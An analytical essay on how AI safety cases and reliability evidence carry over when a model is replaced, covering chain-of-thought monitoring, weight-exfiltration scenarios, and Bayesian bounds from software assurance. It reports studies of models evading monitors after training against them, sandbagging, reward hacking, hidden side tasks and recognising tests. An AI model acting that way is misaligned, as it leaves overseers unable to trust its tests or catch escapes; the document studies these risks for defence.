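Developers use monitoring to catch misbehaviour, and they also cite it, along with test results, as evidence that a model is safe to use. If a monitor has access to less of the next model's reasoning, that evidence weakens, and the conclusions that rest on it may weaken too. How much of the safety case is affected depends on how the developer has structured it.

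### The parts of a safety case

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after the Windscale reactor fire. Railways and offshore oil followed after their own disasters, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). In a safety case, the operator has to argue that it has met a goal set by regulators.

A safety case starts from a top claim, for example that a model will not help a novice make a biological weapon when used through the company's website. The developer breaks this into sub-claims that are easier to check, such as that the model lacks some of the necessary knowledge and that a filter blocks dangerous answers. Each sub-claim needs evidence, such as test scores. Lee and colleagues use "argument" to mean the rule that connects evidence to a claim, for example that a model that can't answer textbook questions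 about a step can't guide anyone through it. The case also rests on assumptions, such as that the model tried its best in the test.

A new version can make the evidence out of date, but it can also mean the rule no longer holds even though the evidence is still correct. For example, a successor with web search might still fail the textbook questions when tested without search, but look up the answers once deployed.

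### Three kinds of argument

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes the main arguments available to AI developers. They can argue that the model can't cause the harm (inability), that safeguards would stop it (control), or that the model could cause the harm but reliably won't (trustworthiness). For systems too advanced for people to assess, a developer might have to defer to another AI system's judgement. Inability is the easiest to show, and companies have mostly relied on it.

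The table shows what happens to each argument when a developer changes only one feature. The middle column covers a network that encodes information differently but gives the same outputs.

| Argument | New architecture | New representations, same outputs | New training objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Lapses: scores on dangerous tasks, especially without written reasoning. Survives: the tasks, and facts about what the harm requires | Lapses: internal evidence that the model lacks some knowledge. Survives: scores | Lapses: scores. Survives: some evidence from filtering the pretraining text, if the text is the same |
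| Control | Lapses: the monitor's catch rate. Survives: evidence of how engineers set up networks and permissions | Lapses: probes. Survives: results from monitors that read text or actions | Lapses: the monitor's catch rate. Survives: evidence of how engineers set up networks and permissions |
| Trustworthiness | Lapses: results of behaviour tests. Survives: the test scenarios, and evidence about rewards and data that have not changed | Lapses: interpretability findings. Survives: results of behaviour tests | Lapses: almost all results about the model's tendencies. Survives: the test scenarios |

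Inability arguments depend on measured limits, and a new architecture or objective can remove a limit without warning in the predecessor's scores. Anthropic had to give up part of such an argument between two neighbouring models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cited Opus 4.6's limited ability to carry out long, complex plans. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) concluded that Mythos Preview might be able to do every task in the company's scenarios for serious harm, given enough computing power, no monitoring and the chance to retry. Anthropic then relied mainly on the model's limited ability to do those tasks secretly and at the first attempt.

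In control arguments, evidence about the model's surroundings stays valid longest. A firewall's settings, for example, are the same whichever model runs behind it. But a monitor's catch rate depends on both the monitor and the model it watches, so a new model can change the rate even if the monitor stays the same.

A new training objective weakens trustworthiness arguments more than a new architecture or representation does. In a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work, Anthropic (2025) cautioned that alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning, so the report's conclusions did not automatically extend to similar later models. Results of behaviour tests still hold if only the model's internal representations change and its outputs stay the same. But two real versions never give exactly the same outputs, so a developer would still need to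 rerun some of the tests to find out how close they are.

### A case that depends on written reasoning

Schulz's own proposal combines an inability argument with a control argument. The first is that the model lacks dangerous abilities when it can't use its chain of thought. The second is that a monitor will detect any dangerous ability the chain of thought adds. Schulz's example is a model that tries to copy itself out of its developer's servers. It can't do this unnoticed if it has to write out the steps and a monitor flags them.

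A known weakness of monitoring is that a chain of thought may leave out what really influenced an answer. Schulz's design avoids this weakness because it requires only that the model can't work out the dangerous part without writing it down. Irrelevant text elsewhere in the chain of thought doesn't affect that condition.

If a new version of the model gets better at reasoning without writing it down, the safety case can no longer claim that the model is harmless without its chain of thought. The claim about the monitor may remain true, since the monitor could still catch every escape the model plans in writing. But the model may now have a way to escape without writing, so the case's top claim no longer follows.

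How much this argument weakens depends on the size of the capability gain. Suppose an escape would take a skilled person four hours, and the odds that a model completes a task without writing equal its 50% time horizon divided by the task's length. (This is METR's curve with $\beta = 1$ and natural logarithms.) With a horizon of 3 minutes, the odds are 3 to 240, a probability of 1.2%. With a horizon of 30 minutes, the probability is 11%. GPT-6 Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol was about this large, although testers measured it on mathematics problems, which may be a poor guide to escaping from servers. A developer who relies on this argument should therefore state in advance how long a horizon it can tolerate.

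Anthropic used similar evidence in its February report, giving a horizon of about 2.4 minutes for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, or 3.3 minutes when the prompt repeated the problem five times. Opus 4.6 also scored highly on a harder mathematics test without written reasoning, but Anthropic attributed this to answers that had leaked into the model's training data.

Such tests are hard to repeat on a successor. A tester who blocks the chain of thought may overestimate the model's unwritten reasoning if the model can still reason in its answer. The tester may underestimate it if the test leaves out meaningless filler tokens, which can give a model extra computation, or if the model underperforms on purpose. For a looped model, testers would also need to use the largest number of passes that anyone might run.

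The claim about the monitor also needs new tests. Schulz recommends a method that gives the model increasing help in hiding its reasoning, such as an explanation of the monitor, ready-made strategies and private space to plan. In the study that introduced this method, enough reinforcement learning against the monitor let the model evade it completely. A monitor that worked on the predecessor could therefore fail on a successor whose training objective put more pressure on the reasoning, perhaps by accident.

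### A case that depends on continued training

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, rely more on theory. They imagine an AI agent that does research for an AI company in a data centre with no outside connection. The developer trains it through debates, in which one AI debater argues for an answer, another estimates how likely each step is to be true, and a simulated human judge decides who wins. The case makes four claims:

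1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases, $\varepsilon'$.
3. While the agent is in use, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, $\varepsilon$.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The limit on errors during use depends on continued training. The developer puts every answer through another debate and regularly updates the agent with the same reward as before. If researchers start asking new kinds of questions and the agent makes new mistakes, the updates should correct them.

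Continued debate training protects against gradual changes to one agent. It covers a successor only if the same kind of update produced it from the old agent. If the developer trains a new network with a different architecture, the old agent's low error rate is no evidence about the new one. The developer must train the new agent through debate and show that it has also reached an equilibrium. If the developer also changes the reward, continued training will push the agent towards a different goal, and the argument for the limit on errors will no longer hold.

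The claim that good debating leads to correct answers should hold up better under a new architecture. It would rest on a proof about the rules of the debate and on evidence about human judgement, neither of which depends on the network's layers. But the simulated judge is also a model, so replacing it would mean re-examining the claim.

A successor could also cause more harm between updates. Let $\rho$ be the most that a single decision can cost, $k$ the number of decisions between updates, and $T$ the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the agent's total shortfall compared with an aligned system is at most of the order of

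$$\rho\, k \sqrt{T}$$

If a successor makes decisions ten times as fast and the developer keeps the old update schedule, $k$ and $T$ both rise tenfold, so the bound grows about 32-fold. Giving the successor more authority would raise $\rho$ as well.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind. To show that training has reached an equilibrium, a developer would need to know that the model isn't deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reward, and nobody knows how to establish this reliably.

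### Tracing the damage in a small case

A developer can trace the effects of a change by recording which features of the model each item of evidence depends on. For example, a company that wants to run a coding agent on its own servers might make it the top claim of its safety case that the agent can't get a copy of its weights out of the company unnoticed. Two separate defences support this claim. One is a monitor, which works if the agent has to write out its reasoning to steal the weights and the monitor catches what it writes. The other is a limit on how much data can leave the network each day.

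| Evidence | Sub-claim it supports | Model features it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent failed every staged theft when it couldn't write out its reasoning | It can't steal the weights without writing | Architecture, objective |
| The monitor caught 95% of staged thefts | The monitor catches written plans | Architecture, objective |
| A probe for theft planning agreed with the monitor | The monitor catches written plans | Architecture, representation, objective |
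| The weights take up 1,000 GB and the limit is 5 GB a day, so a theft would take 200 days | The data limit works | Architecture |
| Security staff couldn't get round the limit | The data limit works | None |

The company now changes the architecture. The successor has the same number of weights but passes its activity through its layers four times. Someone therefore has to review the four items that depend on architecture. The successor may be able to do more without writing, so the old agent's failures no longer count. It may also write less, so the monitor's 95% no longer applies. The probe has only ever read activity from a single pass. But the weights still take up 1,000 GB, so the reviewer can keep that item after a quick check. (The successor's representations will also differ, but only the probe depends on them, and it has already lapsed.)

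Neither sub-claim about monitoring has any support left, so the top claim rests on the data limit alone. Suppose the company had estimated a 5% chance that an attempted theft gets past the monitor and a 2% chance that it gets past the data limit. If the two defences fail independently, an attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. Until the company repeats its monitoring tests, it has to assume that the monitor always fails, which raises that chance twentyfold, to 2%.

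If the company instead retrained the same design from new random weights and got the same outputs, only the probe evidence would become invalid, and the tests of the monitor would still be valid. A new training objective would invalidate all the evidence about monitoring. Since most new versions get some new training, evidence about behaviour will usually need replacing.

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report includes a list of this kind, pairing each important claim with events that would call it into question. For example, the claim that progress is gradual would fail if a new model had five times as many reinforcement learning episodes as the last model the report covered. A newly fine-tuned model would require repeating at least part of the alignment audit, unless the change was a patch that used less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute and was not expected to affect alignment.

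One of the listed events is a new reasoning mechanism that moves dramatically more of the model's reasoning outside human-readable text. Anthropic expected this to usually require a full revision of the report. A looped model that makes dozens of passes would probably qualify, but whether two or four passes would be enough is a matter of judgement.

Anthropic concluded that its report covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not the newer Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. The list therefore worked as intended, but the report already had this gap when Anthropic finalised it in October 2025.

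### Keeping a safety case up to date

Rebuilding the whole safety case for every version would be slow. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping some parts fixed and reassessing the rest. The idea comes from transfer learning, in which engineers freeze many layers of an image classifier and retrain the others.

The developer first builds monitors to check the assumptions in the safety case. For instance, if a speech recogniser was trained only on adult voices, a monitor checks whether children are using it. When a monitor raises an alarm, or the developer wants to change the model, a person works out which parts of the case are affected. Restricting where people can use the system may be enough. Otherwise, the developer retrains the model, repeats the affected stages of the assessment and builds new monitors.

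Picardi and colleagues illustrate this with examples but report no trial. The comparison with frozen layers also fits language models poorly. Freezing a layer keeps its weights the same, whereas DeepSeek let every weight change when it altered the attention in V3.2-Exp. Picardi and colleagues point out that developers may be unable to predict how even small changes in training data will affect a model. The person judging the impact of a change faces the same difficulty.

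Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases in 2024, which would connect claims to current measurements of the model and partly automate revising the case. Lee and colleagues build on this with a pattern for updates. Its top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular change. The developer supports this claim by showing that staff followed the update procedure, that the new version does not do significantly worse than the old one on safety tests, and that regularly measured safety indicators stay within preset limits.

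Lee and colleagues' case study tested a different pattern, for decisions with no agreed right answer. Across 200 synthetic government tenders, a person paired with an AI reviewer was inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two people. Lee and colleagues didn't replace one model with another, so their results don't show how well the pattern for updates works.

Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* automates more of the process by turning each safety result into a machine-readable record of the property tested, the measure, the value, the evidence and the context, including the model's architecture. The record also contains a hash, a short code computed from the model file. The hash changes if any weight changes, so a developer can't accidentally attach an old result to a new model.

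Zhao's software also follows rules for carrying results from one component to the next. A model can memorise its training data even if the dataset contains no personal information, so one rule replaces the dataset's yes-or-no result with a measurement of how hard it is to tell from the model whether a particular record was in that data. If a required result is missing or too low, the software blocks the release.

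Zhao tried a prototype on one system that answers questions by looking up documents, and the prototype blocked releases that broke the safety policy. The trial shows that software can enforce such a policy, but not that developers can write down all the right conditions.

### Assumptions nobody wrote down

A developer can record only the dependencies it knows about. The small case above misses one. It lists the security staff's failure to get round the data limit as independent of the model, but that evidence is reassuring only if the agent is no better than the staff at breaking through networks. That can change from one version to the next, as it did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on AISI's simulated company network. With such a successor, the company could keep relying on its last defence after that defence had stopped working.

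Anthropic's list did allow for this, because it included discovering that a model of similar ability could get its weights out. But Anthropic has also relied on assumptions that turned out to be false. It had tried to keep rewards from influencing its models' written reasoning, then discovered the accidental grading described earlier. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes another case, in which a safeguard failed without any change to the model. A safety classifier had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed. After disclosing the gap, Anthropic raised its earlier rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons.

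The best reply to this objection is for the developer to discard every item of evidence after an update unless someone can show that the change doesn't affect it. A forgotten assumption then leads to extra testing instead of false confidence, but updating the case becomes almost as much work as starting again.

Developers can also set alarms that work even when the cause of a problem is unknown. Anthropic's list includes one that goes off if any audited model attempts something unexpected and egregiously misaligned. Picardi and colleagues suggest counting a self-driving car's emergency stops. These alarms help with failures that begin with minor incidents, but they would give no warning of a model that stole its own weights on its first attempt.

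There is also little evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, even in industries that have used them for decades. Habli and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a safety case can turn into a paperwork exercise. The inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British military aircraft in Afghanistan highlighted this danger. A long list of dependencies could also become a paperwork exercise if nobody acts on it.

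### Arguments from resemblance

Companies also apply evidence from an old model to a new one by arguing that the two are similar. Lee and colleagues count this as reasoning by analogy and warn that analogies weaken as systems diverge in architecture or context.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous, consistent goals of its own, partly because Opus 4.5 had shown no sign of them. The company said this was "not a fully general form of argument". It required an earlier model that had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and had been widely used without warning signs. Anthropic described the differences between the two models as moderate but removed some details to protect its intellectual property, so outside readers can't judge how similar the models are.

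The argument has some force. Many people had used Opus 4.5 in important work and researchers had searched it for signs of misalignment, so they would probably have noticed if it consistently pursued harmful goals. Anthropic also found that problems in released models had generally shown up in its earlier tests. But, as Anthropic acknowledged, a model that could hide its goals for months would have produced the same clean record.

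Anthropic also used Opus 4.5 and earlier models to run and score some of the audit's tests on Opus 4.6. Anthropic trusted these models mainly because people had reviewed their work, but also because Opus 4.5 had behaved as expected in use. A hidden flaw in Opus 4.5 could therefore have affected both the comparison between the two versions and the tests meant to check that comparison.

By April, the argument had weakened. Mythos Preview was further ahead of Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been of their predecessors, so Anthropic gave the comparison less weight. In one test, models had to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. Among models writing long chains of thought, earlier ones succeeded about 0% of the time, while Mythos Preview succeeded 3.8% of the time.

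Anthropic also admitted that it did not know how much risk Mythos Preview posed when it began using the model internally. During training, the company had seen reward hacking that loosely resembled the model's later misbehaviour, but could not tell how that would carry over to real work. So even evidence from the same model's training was not enough to predict its behaviour.

Comparison with a stronger model is safer for some purposes, such as judging whether safeguards can contain a new model. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 noted that the model was less capable than the company's Opus and Mythos models. If safeguards can contain those models, they can probably contain Sonnet 5. But this doesn't show that Sonnet 5 has better tendencies, and Anthropic rated its alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models.

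In an August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also covered two models it had no plans to release. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic described one as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. It described the other, Model 2, as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but without a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

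Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its assessments in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests could no longer measure gains in capability. This is a serious problem for arguments from resemblance, because two models that both get nearly everything right on a test look equally capable even if one is far ahead.

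Neighbouring versions can also differ in unexpected ways. In 2025 Anthropic ran the secret side-task test on Claude Opus 4 and its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 did better overall when the models did not write out their reasoning first. When they wrote it out, Opus 4 could not avoid mentioning the side task, so it was far easier to catch than the less capable Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic was not highly confident that it had drawn out the models' full abilities.

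## How much does testing of an old version say about a new one?

Anthropic's argument from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 left open how much confidence in a new model the previous model's clean record justifies. Engineers who assess nuclear shutdown software and self-driving cars have worked on this problem for years, because they also replace extensively tested systems with barely tested ones. Their methods give a numerical answer, but only after someone estimates how likely it is that the new version is no worse than the old one.

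### Testing a single version

Suppose a developer gives a model 10,000 tasks and it never fails, where a failure might be deleting data without permission. If the model's true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.0003$$

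A model with a failure rate above 3 in 10,000 would get through 10,000 trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 3 in 10,000 the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For any large number $n$ of trials without a failure, the bound is roughly $3/n$.

This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* requires that each task be as likely to come up in testing as in operation, and that whoever marks the tests recognise every failure. The first condition is very hard to meet for a general-purpose model. Suppose the tests left out week-long projects, which make up 1% of real use. The model might fail at all of them, so the bound on its overall failure rate rises from 0.0003 to 0.99 × 0.0003 + 0.01, or about 1 in 100, which is 34 times weaker.

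The trials also have to be independent. If the 10,000 tasks are really 100 situations, each reworded 100 times, and the rewording never changes the result, the developer has only 100 independent trials and the bound is 3 in 100. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make reliability claims extremely optimistic, and derived bounds that allow for doubt about independence. Finally, the failure rate has to stay the same. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, list software updates and the gradual build-up of stored information among the things that can break this assumption.

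Even when all the assumptions hold, showing that a failure is rare takes very many trials. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it causes no more deaths per mile than the average American driver. If none of those miles counted as evidence about an updated version, the manufacturer would have to drive them all again.

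### Adding a successor

Suppose the developer replaces the model and is 90% confident that the new one's failure rate is no higher than the old one's. To combine this with the test results, we have to read the 95% as a degree of belief that the old model's rate is below 3 in 10,000. This is strictly a different claim from the one above, but if every failure rate seemed equally likely before testing, Bayes' rule gives almost exactly the same figure.

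If the old model meets the bound and the new one is no worse, the new one meets it too. This reasoning can go wrong in two ways: the old model may not meet the bound (5%), or the new one may be worse (10%). In the worst case these two possibilities never occur together, so the doubts add up:

$$P(\text{new model meets the bound}) \ge 1 - 0.05 - 0.10 = 0.85$$

If the two doubts were independent, the answer would be 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, so assuming the worst costs very little here.

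Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) give the general rule in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. If $c$ is the confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one and $\alpha$ is the doubt about the old system's bound, the guaranteed confidence that the new system meets the same bound is $c - \alpha$. If that difference is zero or negative, no useful bound follows.

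| Clean trials of the old model | Confidence that its rate is below 3 in 10,000 | Confidence that the new model is no worse | Guaranteed confidence in the same bound for the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95% | 50% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 90% | 85% |
| 15,350 | 99% | 90% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 99% | 94% |

The guarantee for the new model can't be stronger than the confidence that it is no worse than the old one, however long the developer tests the old one. Once the old model has a good record, learning more about the change is more useful than testing the old model further.

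The guarantee also doesn't limit how bad the new model could be in the remaining 15% of cases. It might fail every time, which would make its expected failure rate about 15%. Even a little testing of the new model rules out such extremes. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands and 90% confident that the new one is no worse. Before the new system is tested, its worst-case expected failure rate is 11%. Ten trials without a failure reduce it to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to just over 0.1%, but no number of trials can bring it below 0.1%.

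### Reasoning from the worst case

These worst-case figures come from conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as test results come in. Few people can justify a complete prior. Bishop and colleagues complain that assessors often choose a prior's shape because it is plausible or mathematically convenient, and so base their argument on premises they can't defend.

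Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Xingyu Zhao, Kizito Salako and others developed the conservative version, mostly at City, University of London. The assessor makes only a few statements that the evidence supports, such as "I am 85% confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000". The method then finds the prior that fits those statements and gives the lowest confidence after the test results. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied it to self-driving cars. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) used it to find the worst-case probability that software will keep running without a failure.

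Littlewood and colleagues also used the method to show that an assessor who is certain a new system is no worse than the old one can still be too optimistic about it. This can happen if the assessor uses the old system's distribution of failure rates as the prior for the new one, which is cautious only until the new system's test results arrive. In one example, the old system's expected failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, and the new system then passes 100,000 trials. With the old distribution as the prior, the new system's expected failure rate is about 9 in a million, while the true worst case is 26 in a million.

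The shortcut goes wrong because it assigns some probability to very high failure rates, which trials without failures quickly rule out. The new system could instead have a moderately low failure rate in every case where the old one had a high rate. It would still be no worse than the old system, but ruling out that moderately low rate would take many more trials without failures.

### What trials of the new model add

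Suppose the developer who is 85% confident that the new model fails less than 3 times in 10,000 now sees it pass 1,000 trials. In the worst case, this adds nothing to the original claim. The least favourable prior puts 85% of the belief exactly at 3 in 10,000 and the other 15% just above it. Models with these two rates are almost equally likely to pass 1,000 trials, so passing doesn't help to tell them apart. More trials don't help either, because the 15% could always lie closer to 3 in 10,000. Nobody would actually hold this belief, but the developer has said nothing that rules it out.

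A looser claim, that the new model fails less than 3 times in 1,000, does benefit. The 15% now has to sit above 3 in 1,000, where clean trials count heavily against it. The worst case leaves the 85% at 3 in 10,000, because any lower rate would make the clean record more likely and so raise confidence. The chance of passing 1,000 trials is $0.9997^{1000} = 0.741$ at the lower rate and $0.997^{1000} = 0.0496$ at the higher one. Bayes' rule gives

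$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.741}{0.85 \times 0.741 + 0.15 \times 0.0496} = \frac{0.630}{0.637} \approx 0.988$$

| Clean trials of the new model | Confidence in "below 3 in 10,000" | Confidence in "below 3 in 1,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% |
| 100 | 85% | 88.1% |
| 500 | 85% | 95.6% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 98.8% |
| 2,000 | 85% | 99.9% |

Without any evidence from the old model, 1,000 clean trials of the new model would support the looser claim with about 95% confidence. The old model's 10,000 trials, together with the 90% judgement, reduce the number of new trials needed by about 550, to about 450.

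Testing the old model further would hardly help. In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) derived the limit for an unlimited number of clean trials of the old system. It has the same form as the calculation above, with the 85% replaced by the confidence in "no worse". In this example the limit is 99.3%, half a percentage point above the result for 10,000 trials.

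### When a better record counts against the successor

The developer must hold the 90% confidence after seeing the old model's results. If those results are very good, the new model will have difficulty matching them, so an opinion formed before testing may no longer be justified.

Suppose an assessor gives the old model a 20% chance of being almost perfect and an 80% chance of failing once in 1,000 tasks. The assessor is 90% confident that the new model is no worse, and the 10% chance that it is worse falls entirely in the case where the old one is almost perfect. The old model then passes 5,000 trials. A model that fails once in 1,000 tasks would have only a 0.7% chance of passing them all, so the old model is now about 97% likely to be almost perfect. The assessor's confidence that the new model is no worse therefore drops from 90% to 51%.

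Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, found the same reversal in their worst cases. With a target of one failure in 100 million trials, failure-free trials of the old system strengthened the case for the new one up to about 500 million trials, after which further ones weakened it. They point out that the assessor's statements don't rule out the pessimistic belief behind this result, though they expect readers to object that experience doesn't support it.

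Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini remove the reversal with a stronger assumption, which they call unconditional improvement, that the 90% applies whatever the old system's failure rate is. In the example, the new model would then have a 10% chance of being worse however reliable the old one was, and the 5,000 clean trials would leave the 90% unchanged. This assumption suits a system whose only change is an added independent safety monitor, but it is harder to defend for a retrained language model.

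Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao give the most recent worked example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), where a self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, citing a fall in the share of adverse scenarios from 14% to 9%, though those figures don't imply 90% in particular. They estimate that 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. They don't assume unconditional improvement, but 1,000 scenarios are too few for the reversal to appear. The car itself stays the same, and they leave changes to the system for future work.

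### Learning from past updates

Everything so far depends on the 90% figure, which someone has to justify. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no real case in which an assessor had quantified such a belief.

One source is the developer's record. Salako and colleagues suggest that confidence in a repaired system should depend on how often similar repairs have made earlier systems less reliable. If $k$ past updates were all harmless and every underlying rate of harmless updates seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the next one is harmless is

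$$\frac{k+1}{k+2}$$

Eight harmless updates therefore give an estimate of 90%, and five give 86%. If one of the five had made the model worse, the estimate would be 71%. These estimates depend heavily on the prior when there have been few updates. From five harmless updates in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 55% of such updates are harmless. To conclude that at least 90% are harmless, we would need 29 in a row, which is more updates than most model lineages have had.

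Developers may also be unsure whether a past update was harmless, since comparing two models with very low failure rates takes tens of thousands of trials of each. An update can also improve some properties and worsen others. GPT-6 Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most tests but carried out more unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulations. Past updates are a fair guide to the next one only if it is of the same kind. For example, the effects of eight rounds of extra fine-tuning are little help in predicting the effects of a first round of reinforcement learning with a new reward.

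There is some reason to expect AI to have a worse record than ordinary software. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine-learning systems may simply make the failure rate go up and down. Some updates are clearly harmful. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that the unsafe completion rate of SEAgent, an agent that modifies itself, rose from 39.5% to 55.3% on one benchmark. Self-modification without human review is riskier than a developer's release, so this result is better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens.

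Frequent updates also shorten the time for which a good safety record is useful. Bishop and colleagues' method for releasing a system gradually shows why. If an assessor starts out 90% confident that the system has no dangerous faults, a month without an accident supports about 94% confidence that the next five months of similar use will also be free of accidents. But the calculation assumes that the system doesn't change, and an AI company may well have replaced its model before the five months are over.

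### Testing both versions on the same tasks

A developer who has both models can compare them directly. Giving them the same tasks is much more efficient than testing them separately, because it removes the differences in difficulty between two sets of tasks. Suppose the results on 1,000 tasks are as follows:

| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model passes** | 790 | 10 |
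| **Old model fails** | 30 | 170 |

The old model failed 20% of the time and the new one 18%. If these results had come from two separate sets of 1,000 tasks, the difference would be only 1.1 standard errors, giving about 87% confidence that the new model is no worse. But both models ran the same 1,000 tasks, so the developer can ignore the 960 on which they got the same result. If the models were equally reliable, each would have an even chance of winning any of the other 40. The new model won 30 of them, so a developer who started from even odds can now be about 99.9% confident that it is no worse.

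Pairing helps far less with rare failures. If the old model passes every task, the two models' results can differ only on tasks the new model fails, so the developer learns no more from the paired test than from testing the new model alone. If the new model also passes every task, the developer still doesn't know which model is better.

A developer can produce more failures by choosing harder tasks, but then has to assume that the model that does better on hard tasks also does better in normal use. Suppose the old model fails on 10% of hard tasks and 1 in 10,000 ordinary ones, and the new one on 5% of hard tasks and 5 in 10,000 ordinary ones. On a test of only hard tasks, the new model fails half as often as the old one. But if one task in 1,000 is hard in real use, the new model fails almost three times as often there.

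The developer should also record what kind of failure occurred. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that logs that list failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. In their example, a car's safety monitor makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions: two false alarms and two missed dangers. A new version that also made four mistakes would be much more dangerous if all four were missed dangers.

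### Models that recognise tests

A model that behaves better when it recognises a test violates the assumption that tests resemble use. Suppose such a model passes 10,000 trials but recognises half of them as tests. Only the other 5,000 are evidence about real use, so the upper bound on its failure rate doubles to 6 in 10,000. If it recognises 99% of the trials, the bound is 3 in 100, and if it recognises all of them, the trials provide no bound.

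To calculate these figures, the developer must know which trials the model recognised as tests. The model's chain of thought may show this, as Astra's sometimes did in Apollo's tests. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and newer models write less. A cautious developer would therefore treat the number of recognised trials as unknown and possibly large.

Paired comparisons are also biased when one version recognises tests more often than the other. Suppose both models fail on 2% of real tasks and never fail in a test they recognise. If the old model recognises 10% of tests and the new one 50%, their measured failure rates will be 1.8% and 1.0%. The new model will appear almost twice as safe, although it fails just as often in real use. Running more tests will make the developer more confident in this wrong result without correcting the bias.

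Realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI tried this by replaying employees' past coding tasks, though Astra still sometimes mentioned that it might be in a test. Results from real use avoid the problem if the model has no reason to think anyone is testing it, but they arrive only after release, and someone has to notice the failures.

### Knowing what the developer changed

Knowing what changed can support the claim that a new version is no worse than the old one, without many trials. Salako and colleagues say the strongest case is a system with an added safety monitor that can step in but can't otherwise interfere. The new system then fails only in situations where the old one would have failed too, so its failure rate can't be higher. A developer who adds an output filter to an unchanged model could make this argument. Some doubt would remain, because added safety equipment has occasionally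 made systems less safe.

Fixing known defects gives weaker support, because a fix can introduce new faults. A better development process gives even weaker support. It may produce safer systems on average, but the new system could be an unusually bad result of the better process, or the old one an unusually good result of the worse process. Most new language models fall into this last group, because their developers have changed the data and training in ways they expect to help but can't trace the effect on every kind of task.

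For conventional software, Littlewood and colleagues also mention tools that check huge numbers of possible paths through a program against a specification, but language models have no specification of this kind. Bloomfield and Rushby think the inner workings of machine-learning systems are too opaque to allow the understanding that justifies high confidence in other critical systems. They prefer to surround machine-learning systems with simpler safeguards that engineers can check.

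Detailed knowledge of an old version can also be misleading. The designers of the Ariane 5 rocket reused a navigation unit that had worked well on Ariane 4, believing that the new rocket would place no greater demands on it. They were wrong, and the first Ariane 5 was destroyed in flight.

### Why some assumption about the change is unavoidable

Could a developer avoid all these judgements by testing the old model so thoroughly that the new one must be safe as well? The mathematics rules this out. Write $x_A$ for the old model's failure rate and $x_B$ for the new one's. The probability of $n$ clean trials of the old model is

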